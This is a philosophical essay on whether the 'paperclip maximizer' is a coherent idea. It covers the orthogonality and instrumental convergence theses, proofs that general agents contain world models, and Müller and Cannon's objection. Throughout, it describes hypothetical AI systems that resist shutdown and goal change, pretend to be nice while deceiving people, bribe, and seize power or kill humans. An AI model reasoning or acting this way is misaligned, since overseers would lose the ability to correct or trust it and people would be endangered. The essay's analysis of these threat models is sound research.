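# Can a General Intelligence Have Only One Goal? The Charge That the Paperclip Maximizer Is Inconsistent

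## The paperclip maximizer and the charge against it

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Writers on the risks of AI have used it since 2003 to argue that a machine could think better than any person and still care about nothing that people care about. In the usual telling, the machine outwits everyone who tries to stop it, then turns the Earth and a good deal of space into paperclips and paperclip factories. It harms people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain matter it can use, not because it bears them a grudge.

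The inconsistency charge is that the paperclip maximizer is supposed to have a general mind when it seizes power but a narrow one when it considers its goal. A machine that can take over the world has to understand a great deal, including itself and the many different things that other agents want, and some critics do not see how such a mind could go on wanting only paperclips.

### Where the example came from

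The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the example into an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Much of the paper warns against picturing such an intellect as just another gadget or as a very clever human. To illustrate the second warning, he imagines two machines. One has the supreme goal of serving humanity, or some particular human, and has no wish to free itself. The other has a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to alter it. Both illustrate that a clever machine need not share human motives, such as a love of freedom or a sense of what is worth doing.

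Bostrom returns to the paperclips near the end of the paper, where he considers how things could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since around 2000, used paperclips in public a few months before Bostrom's paper appeared. On 11 March 2003, he wrote to the Extropians mailing list of "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that the aim looks stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral make-up. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from late July to early August, and the text appeared on his website within days. We can't tell from these dates who thought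 of the idea first, because authors submit conference papers months ahead and the two men knew each other's work. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also had different accidents in mind. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. According to a historical note in the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the designers aim at one goal, but the machine's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to any human. The newer name reflects this by replacing paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles.

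According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir no feelings, whereas a machine that cures cancer or wins wars would have readers arguing about cancer and war. Neither version of the example is a forecast that somebody will order paperclips, so it doesn't matter to either that a sensible company would never ask for this. The inconsistency charge is a different objection, which would stand even if a foolish company did ask.

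### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim behind the example the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles". If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent. The "more or less" allows for some odd exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would soon stop being intelligent.

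Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which later writers call instrumental intelligence. He distinguishes it from rationality in any richer sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because his point requires only that the man could still be a superb planner.

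Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them, a machine might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if beliefs alone can sometimes motivate, a strong enough standing desire could still override them.

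The thesis is about what is possible in principle. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any chosen goal would be easy in practice, but he expects simple goals, such as making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on a particular island, to be easier to build in than human values.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone who saves money to visit a sister wants the money as a means, and may want the visit for its own sake. For the paperclip maximizer, steel, electricity and influence over governments are instrumental. Any competent agent often changes its instrumental goals. If aluminium turns out to make more paperclips per dollar, the maximizer switches from steel to aluminium, but its final goal stays the same.

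Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, supplies one for this case: count the paperclips, and weight each by the number of seconds it lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are ever *n* paperclips, and they last *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ seconds, then

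*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

No agent knows for certain what its actions will bring about, so for each action the maximizer multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose it can run a factory that is certain to yield 1,000 paperclips, or attempt a coup that has a one in a hundred chance of yielding a million and otherwise yields none. If the paperclips all last equally long, the factory is worth 1,000 and the coup 10,000, so it attempts the coup. A person would object that people might die, but deaths affect the total only if they change the number of paperclips.

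As Yudkowsky describes it, a paperclip maximizer prefers the action it expects to produce the most paperclips, out of those whose consequences it has evaluated. It does not have to evaluate every possible action, which no real machine could do.

### Instrumental convergence

The coup points to a second claim in the 2012 paper, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on the idea. The goals he discusses are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to seek more resources. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then go on gathering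 resources to keep rechecking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, so long as it has nothing better to do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish its strong form, on which a wide range of agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Goal preservation, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its final goal, is the item on the list that bears most directly on the inconsistency charge. A machine that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it turns itself into a machine that wants something else, so the change is a bad idea by the only standard it has when it decides. Bostrom had already argued this in 2003, using the example that someone who seeks to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend now. He limited the argument to agents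 with a clearly identified top goal, which humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have.

### Representing, holding and revising a goal

People on both sides of this dispute use words such as "reflect on", "question" and "consider" for what a mind can do with a goal, without distinguishing three things that can occur separately.

A chess coach preparing a pupil to play White against a particular rival has to work out what Black should do. The coach looks for Black's best replies and traps, and may play Black's side for an hour as hard as the rival will. In doing so, the coach represents the goal of winning as Black, which means thinking about that goal, predicting what an agent with it would do, and planning as if one had it. But the goal the coach holds, meaning the one that guides the coach's own actions, is still for the pupil to win. The coach therefore passes Black's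 best ideas to the pupil, so that the pupil can defeat them.

Suppose that after months of studying the rival's games, the coach falls in love with the way the rival plays, stops caring whether the pupil wins, and wants the rival to have the title. The coach has replaced one final goal with another. Switching the pupil to a better opening would not change the final goal, because the coach would still want the pupil to win.

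The coach could have gone on representing Black's goal for a whole career without ever coming to hold it. Or perhaps nobody can study an opponent so closely for so long and remain unmoved. The example separates the three ideas but leaves open how strongly the first tends to lead to the third in a very capable mind.

### The inconsistency charge

In this charge, "general intelligence" means the ability to do well in virtually all the domains in which humans think.

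1. A machine that took over the world against human resistance would need general intelligence.
2. Either the machine can represent final goals other than its own, including goals it could have had itself, or it cannot.
3. First branch: suppose it cannot. Then it cannot think about what other agents want, or about what it might itself have been. It is not general, and by step 1 it does not take over the world.
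4. Second branch: suppose it can. Then it can set its own goal beside the others and ask which is worth pursuing, and something must explain why it never adopts one of them.
5. The story offers no explanation that fits a general mind. It declares the goal fixed, and so takes away the generality that it granted for the takeover.
6. So no single machine fits the whole story.

The first branch is about ability, and a critic can make this argument without saying anything about morality. A machine that cannot understand why people guard their children or their money will plan badly against people. The forum essay *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* makes a similar argument. It starts from whichever program would make the most paperclips, infers that such a program could never ask why it is making them, and concludes that what people imagine as a paperclip maximizer is a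 set of specialised tools, none of them generally intelligent.

In the second branch, the critic grants that the machine has full understanding and asks what keeps its goal fixed. This is only a request for an explanation. To show an inconsistency, the critic must add that a general mind that really compared its goal with others would eventually give up paperclips, or at least that nothing compatible with its generality could rule this out. Some critics support this claim by appealing to moral truth, which they expect any sufficiently good thinker to find. Others point to human beings, who sometimes examine their goals and change them.

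Critics often say that defenders of the example rely on incompatible assumptions. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask in their title whether we can "have it both ways", with general intelligence for the takeover and merely instrumental intelligence for the fixed goal. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, goes further and calls the maximizer "a logical contradiction", arguing that no physical intelligence in the real world could combine unlimited intelligence with an arbitrarily narrow goal. There is a separate argument over calling the machine "monomaniacal".

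The charge is close to an older puzzle. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) used the name "singularity paradox" for the observation that "superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense". His main example is a machine ordered to make all people happy. Any human knows roughly what the order means, but the machine might kill everyone so that nobody is left to be unhappy, or surgically fix smiles on people's faces. The machine in this paradox seems to misunderstand its order, whereas the inconsistency charge is about why a machine would keep its goal even if it understood everything perfectly well.

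The charge of inconsistency is also much stronger than the complaint that the story is far-fetched. Even if nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer, or no training method would produce one, the machine could still be possible. To call it a contradiction is to say that it is impossible in the way a married bachelor is. One coherent description of a general agent that keeps a single fixed goal would refute that claim, even if the agent were far too expensive to build.

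## A maximizer that cannot conceive of any other goal

The first branch of the charge concerns a machine that cannot represent any final goal except making paperclips. It cannot conceive of making staples as a goal, and it cannot understand what a steel merchant or a government wants. The forum essay *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* argues in detail that such a machine would not be general.

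### The abilities the machine would lack

The author imagines a contest for the best paperclip-making program, held in a simulated Earth where every program that can run on finite hardware gets a robot body. The author infers that the winner could not question its goal or reprogram itself with a different one, because a program that did so would make fewer paperclips. The author then lists what else the winner would lack.

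A maximizer that cannot conceive of any other goal would lack doubt and self-reflection, at least about its purpose. It could ask whether a factory is efficient, but never why it is making paperclips. It would also have to ignore ethics, or else believe that making paperclips is the most ethical pursuit in the universe. A general mind applies what it learns in one field to others, so the maximizer would need a barrier around the subject of goals, and nobody can say how that barrier would affect the rest of its thinking. It would not know how little it knew about morality. It could not combine ideas freely, since some combinations would lead it to question its goal. Its reasoning would be incoherent, because it would examine everything except the aim that all its actions serve. The author admits that a designer might easily patch some of these gaps, and bases the conclusion on their number.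 A program with so many gaps would be a bundle of specialised tools, like a set of chess engines operating in a more complicated world.

The contest doesn't show that the winner would be unable to conceive of other goals. Counting paperclips eliminates programs that give up making them, but not programs that can think about giving up. A program could question its goal every day and lose only a few seconds of production, as long as it kept the goal. And if the simulated Earth has people in it, a program that understands what people want will probably beat one that doesn't, so the contest would favour some of the abilities that the winner is supposed to lack.

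A commenter raised a different objection, that most people use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for any AI that handles many kinds of problems in many settings, about as broadly and as well as a person does. That includes some AIs that can't question their final goals but are good at plenty of other things. The author replied that an army of robots run by specialised tools would lose to one run by a true general intelligence, because war takes imagination, a grasp of the big picture and a sense of one's own limits. The commenter answered that the AI best at winning wars presumably wouldn't need to question its goal.

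The point about armies is the paper's best, because it concerns what a machine can do rather than what we should call it, but it supports only part of the conclusion. A general can work out where the enemy will attack without ever wondering whether the war is just, but will find this much harder if he cannot imagine what the enemy wants.

Recent definitions mostly agree with the commenter. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and the "executive functions" involved in planning. It treats alignment with human values separately, because alignment concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A machine could therefore perform extremely well on all ten faculties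 without ever wavering from its goal of making paperclips.

However, two of the ten faculties are a problem for a machine that cannot conceive of other goals. Social cognition is the ability to interpret social information and respond to it appropriately, and metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, defines a general AI as one that develops a general understanding of the world, including itself. A machine that meets this definition should know that it has a goal. Totschnig argues separately about whether it would then change the goal.

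### Buying steel

A paperclip maximizer can make more paperclips if it understands what other agents want, even though it doesn't share their goals. Suppose it has 100 dollars, a kilo of steel yields 1,000 paperclips, and the only seller accepts no less than 4 dollars a kilo. If the machine has a good model of what the seller wants, it offers 4 dollars a kilo, gets 25 kilos and makes 25,000 paperclips. With a rougher model, it might offer 5 dollars to be safe and make only 20,000. A machine that cannot conceive of anyone wanting anything but paperclips offers the seller paperclips. The seller has no use for them, so the machine gets no steel and makes no paperclips.

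As long as conditions stay the same, a program could buy steel using only a rule learned from experience, such as that 4 dollars buys a kilo. People buy from vending machines in the same way, without asking what the machine wants. But the rule fails if the seller's rent doubles and the price rises, or if the seller reads in a newspaper what the buyer plans to do with the steel and refuses to sell at any price. To predict these changes, the program needs rules that link the price to the seller's costs and the sale to the seller's wish to stay alive. Rules that can predict the seller in all such cases amount to an account of what the seller wants, whatever form the program stores them in.

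A maximizer that cannot conceive of any other goal has even more trouble when it faces rivals. Suppose a toy maker wants the same 20 kilos of steel and would lose money at any price above 4.90 dollars a kilo. A machine that knows this bids 5 dollars and gets the steel. If it instead mistakes the toy maker for another paperclip maximizer, it expects no contest, because two agents that both want as many paperclips as possible in the world would let the better manufacturer have the steel. It therefore bids too low and loses. In the usual story, the maximizer also has to get past inspectors, police forces and armies. Their members want such things as safety for their children, and the maximizer could hardly deceive them without knowing what would reassure them.

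Even without other people, the machine would need to represent targets other than paperclips, because long plans have intermediate steps. To fetch the steel it must hire a truck, and while it plans the truck's route, it is looking for actions that get the truck to the warehouse by noon. It considers paperclips only when it compares whole plans. So its planner has to accept many targets, and a planner that general could also accept "as many staples as possible", since the search for means is the same whether or not anyone wants the end for its own sake. A designer could block staples as a target, but then the machine would make fewer paperclips if it ever needed to make and sell staples to pay for steel.

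Yudkowsky makes the same point about humans in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, although we still would not want paperclips for their own sake. We would be representing the maximizer's goal without holding it, just as a maximizer would be representing a goal it doesn't hold if it planned how to make staples in order to buy steel.

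*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?* questions how a machine with this goal would learn so much. A Go program can learn from winning and losing because nearly every stone on the board affects the result. Most things in the natural world affect paperclips only remotely, so a system that learned solely from its paperclip count might never form the concept of a dog. The essay suggests that general intelligence is likelier to come from systems that first learn to model the world, and leaves open whether anyone could give those systems a final goal. A maximizer that buys steel would have some reason to learn about dogs, since a guard dog at the warehouse can affect paperclip production. Such lessons would be rare, so it is fair to doubt that anyone could train a maximizer from scratch on paperclips alone, but that doesn't make the finished machine contradictory.

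### A proof that general agents contain world models

The steel example is informal, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about a precisely defined class of agents in *General agents contain world models*. A world model is an agent's internal means of predicting the results of its actions. Researchers apply the term to many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that one can view even an agent's way of choosing actions as containing a model of the world. In the proof, a world model is a set of estimated probabilities. For each situation *s*, action *a* and next situation *s*′, the model gives an estimate *P̂* of the true probability *P* that doing *a* in *s* leads to *s*′.

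The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, the agent can always see which situation it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any situation to any other. Somebody gives the agent a goal instead of rewards, and the agent picks each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. The theorem also assumes that the full rule for picking actions, called the agent's policy, involves no randomness.

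A simple goal is to bring about a situation or take an action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, and a composite goal can offer a choice between chains. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of links in its longest chain. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth, with a failure rate *δ*. This means its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

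For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate of every *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

If an event has a true probability of 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and by at most 0.05 at depth 201. Even if the agent has a failure rate of one half at depth 201, the estimate is within about 0.07. These limits don't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

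The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices in a series of either-or goals. Suppose the seller accepts an offer with probability 0.7 each time, and an experimenter wants to find this number from the agent's behaviour. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can meet by making the offer ten times and having the seller accept either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first move, say by going through the left door for "at most *r*" or the right door for "more than *r*".

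When *r* is 0, the agent goes right, because the seller will almost certainly accept at least once. The experimenter then raises *r* by one at a time. At *r* = 6, the chance of at most six acceptances is 35%, so a perfect agent still goes right. At *r* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it goes left. An agent that switches at seven is acting as if the seller's probability of accepting lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More offers narrow this range, but an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it. By repeating this for every situation, action and outcome, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole model without looking inside the agent.

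Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition. The world models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A second theorem shows that the first doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely each outcome is.

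*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later relaxed the theorem's assumptions, extending it to agents that see only part of their situation and to agents that choose partly at random. The first extension brings the theorem closer to ordinary life, where a buyer cannot see the lowest price a seller would accept.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we shouldn't expect an agent to be good at everything. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal, and its choices depend only on its goal and its present situation, then for any fixed failure rate there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it fails more often. But they also show that doing well on goals that depend on one particular step is enough to certify the part of the agent's world model that covers that step. A general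 agent could therefore have an excellent model of steel merchants and a poor one of opera. But a maximizer trying to take over would need a good model of the people who might stop it.

### What the proof implies about an agent with one goal

The agents in the proof accept whatever goal somebody gives them, whereas the paperclip maximizer has one goal of its own. The theorem therefore does not show that a maximizer must contain a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that recovering the full model requires the agent's policy for multiple goals. An experimenter can't offer the maximizer the choice between the two doors, because it cares how often the seller accepts only as far as this affects paperclips. If the maximizer goes right, the experimenter learns only that it expects more paperclips that way. In a simple enough world, it might need no model at all. If pressing one lever always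 made more paperclips than anything else, a machine that only pressed that lever would be a perfect maximizer.

The real world is not like that, and there are two ways to connect the proof to a maximizer that operates in it. The first is to apply the theorem to the maximizer's planner. If the maximizer works by handing subgoals to a planner, and the planner is competent at a wide enough range of them, then the planner is itself an agent that can take many goals. This argument goes beyond what the paper proves about whole agents, and it depends on the maximizer's internal design. But that design fits the machine most people picture, which can plan both a truck route and a coup.

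The second way keeps the goal fixed and changes the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with a single utility function that must keep choosing well after many different changes to its environment. For example, a machine might have to choose every morning between ordering steel and ordering aluminium. The yield of each depends on deliveries, which depend on whether the miners are on strike, which depends on their pay. If the machine still makes the best choice whenever someone raises the miners' pay, closes the port, or changes any other cause, then for almost all problems of this kind its choices reveal a correct causal model of everything that influences its utility, including the miners. If its choices are slightly worse, they reveal an approximate model.

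This is closer to what the critic needs, since the agent never has any goal but its own. However, Richens and Everitt prove it only for decisions that do not influence the environment on which the utility depends. Predicting the weather is such a decision, and so is the morning order if the buyer is too small to move the market. The proof doesn't cover a machine that builds factories and bribes officials, because it constantly changes its environment. The claim that a world-conquering maximizer would need a model of people still rests mainly on examples like the steel purchase. I don't expect many people to dispute it, though, since the proofs reach a similar conclusion for simpler agents.

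Neither proof is about reflection. Richens and colleagues say they show that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also note that an accurate model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined goal. A maximizer with such a model would have the information it needed to plan how to make staples or promote human happiness. But because the model is equally useful for every goal, having it gives the machine no reason to prefer one of them.

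### Whether defenders ever assumed such a machine

The first branch of the charge is right about the machine it describes. A machine that could not represent any goal but its own would fail at bargaining, anticipating rivals and most long plans, so it would not be general even in the commenter's undemanding sense. A self-copying paperclip factory of this kind might still kill millions of people, as a plague can without a model of anybody. But it would not outwit anyone, and we could describe it consistently without ever calling it intelligent.

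The defenders describe a maximizer that can understand goals other than its own. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence already included social skills. Yudkowsky writes that a paperclip maximizer need not have "any weird defects of reflectivity". It could predict with extreme accuracy what humans would say and think about right and wrong, and it could "pretend to be nice (for now)" if that led to more paperclips. He says the strong form of his thesis would be false if a maximizer had to be kept from realising how pointless paperclips are, and this made it less intelligent than a mind that pursued paperclips for pay. The essay on impossibility claims that something very close to this is true, so the two sides agree that such blindness would be a handicap but disagree about whether it is necessary.

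Yudkowsky suggests that the maximizer computes nothing about what is right or justified, and only works out which actions lead to how many paperclips. Although this can sound as if the maximizer cannot conceive of other goals, it can represent a goal without holding it. For example, what a judge will think is right is a question of fact, and the answer may well affect the number of paperclips. The maximizer can therefore study the judge's morality closely without choosing its own actions by it.

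Nothing in the defenders' description of the paperclip maximizer requires it to be unaware of where its goal came from, but critics sometimes assume that it is. The recent essay *no strong orthogonality from selection pressure* grants that a paperclip maximizer may be possible somewhere in the space of minds, but objects that one that permanently seized power would be "a highly contradictory creature", because it would have to be reflective enough to conquer everyone yet too oblivious to notice that its goal was an accident of its training. The defenders' maximizer could know exactly how it came to want paperclips, and the critic would then have to explain why knowing this should make it stop wanting them.

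## A Go-playing superintelligence that plots but does not reflect

A critic who grants that a paperclip maximizer could understand other goals can still ask what would keep it attached to its own. This is the second branch of the charge, and Müller and Cannon have made the most careful academic version of it. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that can think of robbing a bank, bribing its opponent and killing everyone on Earth, but can't think that anything matters more than winning at Go. They argue that nobody has given a good reason why its thinking should stop there.

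### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The official target of the paper is an argument that AI poses an existential risk, such as a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon reconstruct it like this:

1. Singularity claim: superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and humans would not control it.
2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

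They believe both premises, provided that we read each one charitably. The trouble is that a charitable reading gives "intelligence" a different meaning each time. People who make the singularity claim mean general intelligence like ours, only greater. People who defend the orthogonality thesis mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. If we write *g* for general and *i* for instrumental, the argument becomes:

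1. Superintelligence-*g* could realistically arrive, and humans would not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence-*i* can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligence-*g,i* is an existential risk.

This version is invalid, meaning its conclusion could be false even if both premises were true. The same mistake is easier to see in this argument: anyone with good hands can play this sonata; a person can have good hands whatever their musical training; so a person with no musical training can play this sonata. If "good hands" means a pianist's fingers in the first premise and playing cards in the second, both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

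A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of a general mind. They are right as a matter of logic. A champion shot-putter can weigh 140 kilos, but nobody that heavy will win a decathlon, which includes a 1,500-metre race as well as the shot put. But a critic still has to identify a part of general intelligence that rules out wanting only paperclips, as the race rules out weighing 140 kilos. Müller and Cannon propose the ability to reflect on goals.

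### Stepping back

One way to repair the argument is to claim that the orthogonality thesis is true of general intelligence too. Müller and Cannon doubt this because people can reflect on their goals, as we do when our goals conflict and we have to decide which matters more. Philosophers usually hold people morally responsible only if they can respond to reasons, including moral ones. Even someone whose parents had raised them to count grains of sand or make paperclips could think about this aim and give it up. A mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon say the thesis needs "very substantial new arguments" before anyone should believe it of general intelligence.

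The science fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the same complaint to a wider public in 2017 with *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which discusses an AI that Elon Musk had imagined. Musk's machine is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such machines could solve problems no human can, yet never stop to ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, as almost every adult has. He calls this ability insight and thinks it would be the best test of human-level thinking in a machine. He then realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them are presumably capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

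Chiang's comparison with corporations partly undermines his complaint. If a company full of reflective people can carry on unchanged, the ability to reflect doesn't guarantee a change of course. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, uses Facebook as an example. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, since it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A company is not a single mind, though, so the example doesn't show whether one mind could know such a thing and not care.

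Chiang also writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own interests or anyone else's. He is surely right that it isn't in anyone else's interests, but if the machine wants only strawberries, a planet of strawberry fields is about the best thing that could happen to it. It could regret the result only if it wanted something besides strawberries, and Chiang doesn't explain where that other desire would come from.

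The human evidence has a similar gap, because it shows that a general mind can revise its goals but not that every general mind must. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible general mind would keep wanting paperclips, so examples of minds that behave differently can't refute it. Clever people also don't all settle on the same aims when they reflect. One spends years on a theorem and another in a monastery, and each may think the other's pursuit is worthless.

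Müller and Cannon also take the thesis to deny "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". This misreads Bostrom's thesis, which is about which final goals an agent could have, not what it can reflect on. Dung makes this point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a later reply to Müller and Cannon. He accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but says it might have no motive to change it.

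### The foot soldier and the general

A defender can also try to repair the argument by claiming that instrumental intelligence alone would be enough for a machine to escape human control. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have superhuman instrumental intelligence and nothing more, although they suspect that such a machine would have to understand agents and their intentions. They then ask why programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go far better than any human, are not already a threat to humanity. They point out that a chess program knows nothing about the rest of the world, or even what the pieces look like.

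Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean the range of things that an agent treats as relevant to a problem. An ordinary chess program never looks beyond the frame of the board. Omohundro, who pioneered work on instrumental convergence, imagined one that does, with the goal of playing chess as well as possible. After improving itself, it realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play at all if it doesn't survive. Müller and Cannon add that it might go on to study its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest plan is to kill all humans. They agree that this machine would be dangerous, but only because it no longer thinks solely about chess moves.

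People move between frames all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon's main example is an army. A foot soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Describing both simply as problem solvers misses the difference between working within one frame and moving between frames.

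That difference is real, but the general in this example never questions the war. She changes the frame only to help her side win, so she changes her instrumental goals and keeps her final goal. This makes her a fair example of the machine the defenders have in mind. The adult at the chessboard is similar, because beating the child was never what the adult cared about most. Real generals sometimes lose faith in a war, but usually because they also care about their soldiers or their country, whereas a paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips.

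Müller and Cannon would object to stopping the widening at that point, because "the line seems to be arbitrary." If a machine can work out that it won't win any games once someone has switched it off, it can tell what is relevant to its situation. They see no reason why it would never realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant too.

### Fourteen thoughts

To show how arbitrary the line looks, Müller and Cannon list fourteen thoughts that might occur to "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to them, defenders of the standard argument must believe that the machine can have these four:

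1. I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to pay her.
2. I can't win if someone turns me off.
3. The more of the world I dominate, the better my chances of achieving my goals.
4. I should kill all humans, because I would then be more likely to win.

But the defenders must also believe that it can't have any of these ten:

5. It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery.
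6. I am responsible for what I do.
7. Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may make them suffer and violate their rights.
8. Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
9. It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
10. Stabbing the human hurts them, so I should avoid it, other things being equal.
11. Some things matter more than my winning at Go.
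12. It is better for my goals to fit together than to conflict.
13. Not all goals are equally good.
14. It is better for overall utility to be as high as possible than as low as possible.

A scheming machine would need some of the thoughts that this list rules out. It could hardly threaten to stab its opponent without knowing that stabbing hurts, or plan to dominate the world without expecting people to suffer and resist. It would also have a practical reason to want consistent goals, since a machine that wanted both to win and to lose the same game would waste effort.

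The word "should" also changes meaning between the fourth thought, that the machine should kill all humans, and the tenth, that it should avoid stabbing someone. In the fourth it means only that killing them would help the machine win, but in the tenth it has to mean that stabbing is wrong even if it makes no difference to the game. A machine could fully understand the second meaning and still choose its moves by the first.

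Müller and Cannon posted their paper on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, and asked for criticism. One reader tested the list by putting a person in the machine's position. In the reader's scenario, someone has locked up the human race and left you in a simulated world where the other "people" are unconscious imitations. Everyone will go free if White wins a certain game of Go, and be tortured for ever if Black wins. You would gladly bribe the imitation person playing Black, and you would do whatever it took to stay alive until the game ended. You would still understand the thoughts about honour and promises, but they would no longer affect what you did. The reader argued that a machine that cared only about Go could treat real people this way without holding any false beliefs about them.

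In the same discussion, Müller and Cannon explained that by "overall utility" they meant Jeremy Bentham's idea of more pleasure and less pain. They said readers didn't have to agree that more overall utility was better, only that the thought was worth considering. On their interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, an agent cannot consider it. Another reader replied that the thesis doesn't rule this out, because an agent can consider any proposition without being motivated by it.

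Much of the disagreement depends on this point. If Müller and Cannon's interpretation were correct, the orthogonality thesis would require a machine that could not even represent other goals, like the machine that could not buy steel.

### Being able to think something and concluding that it is true

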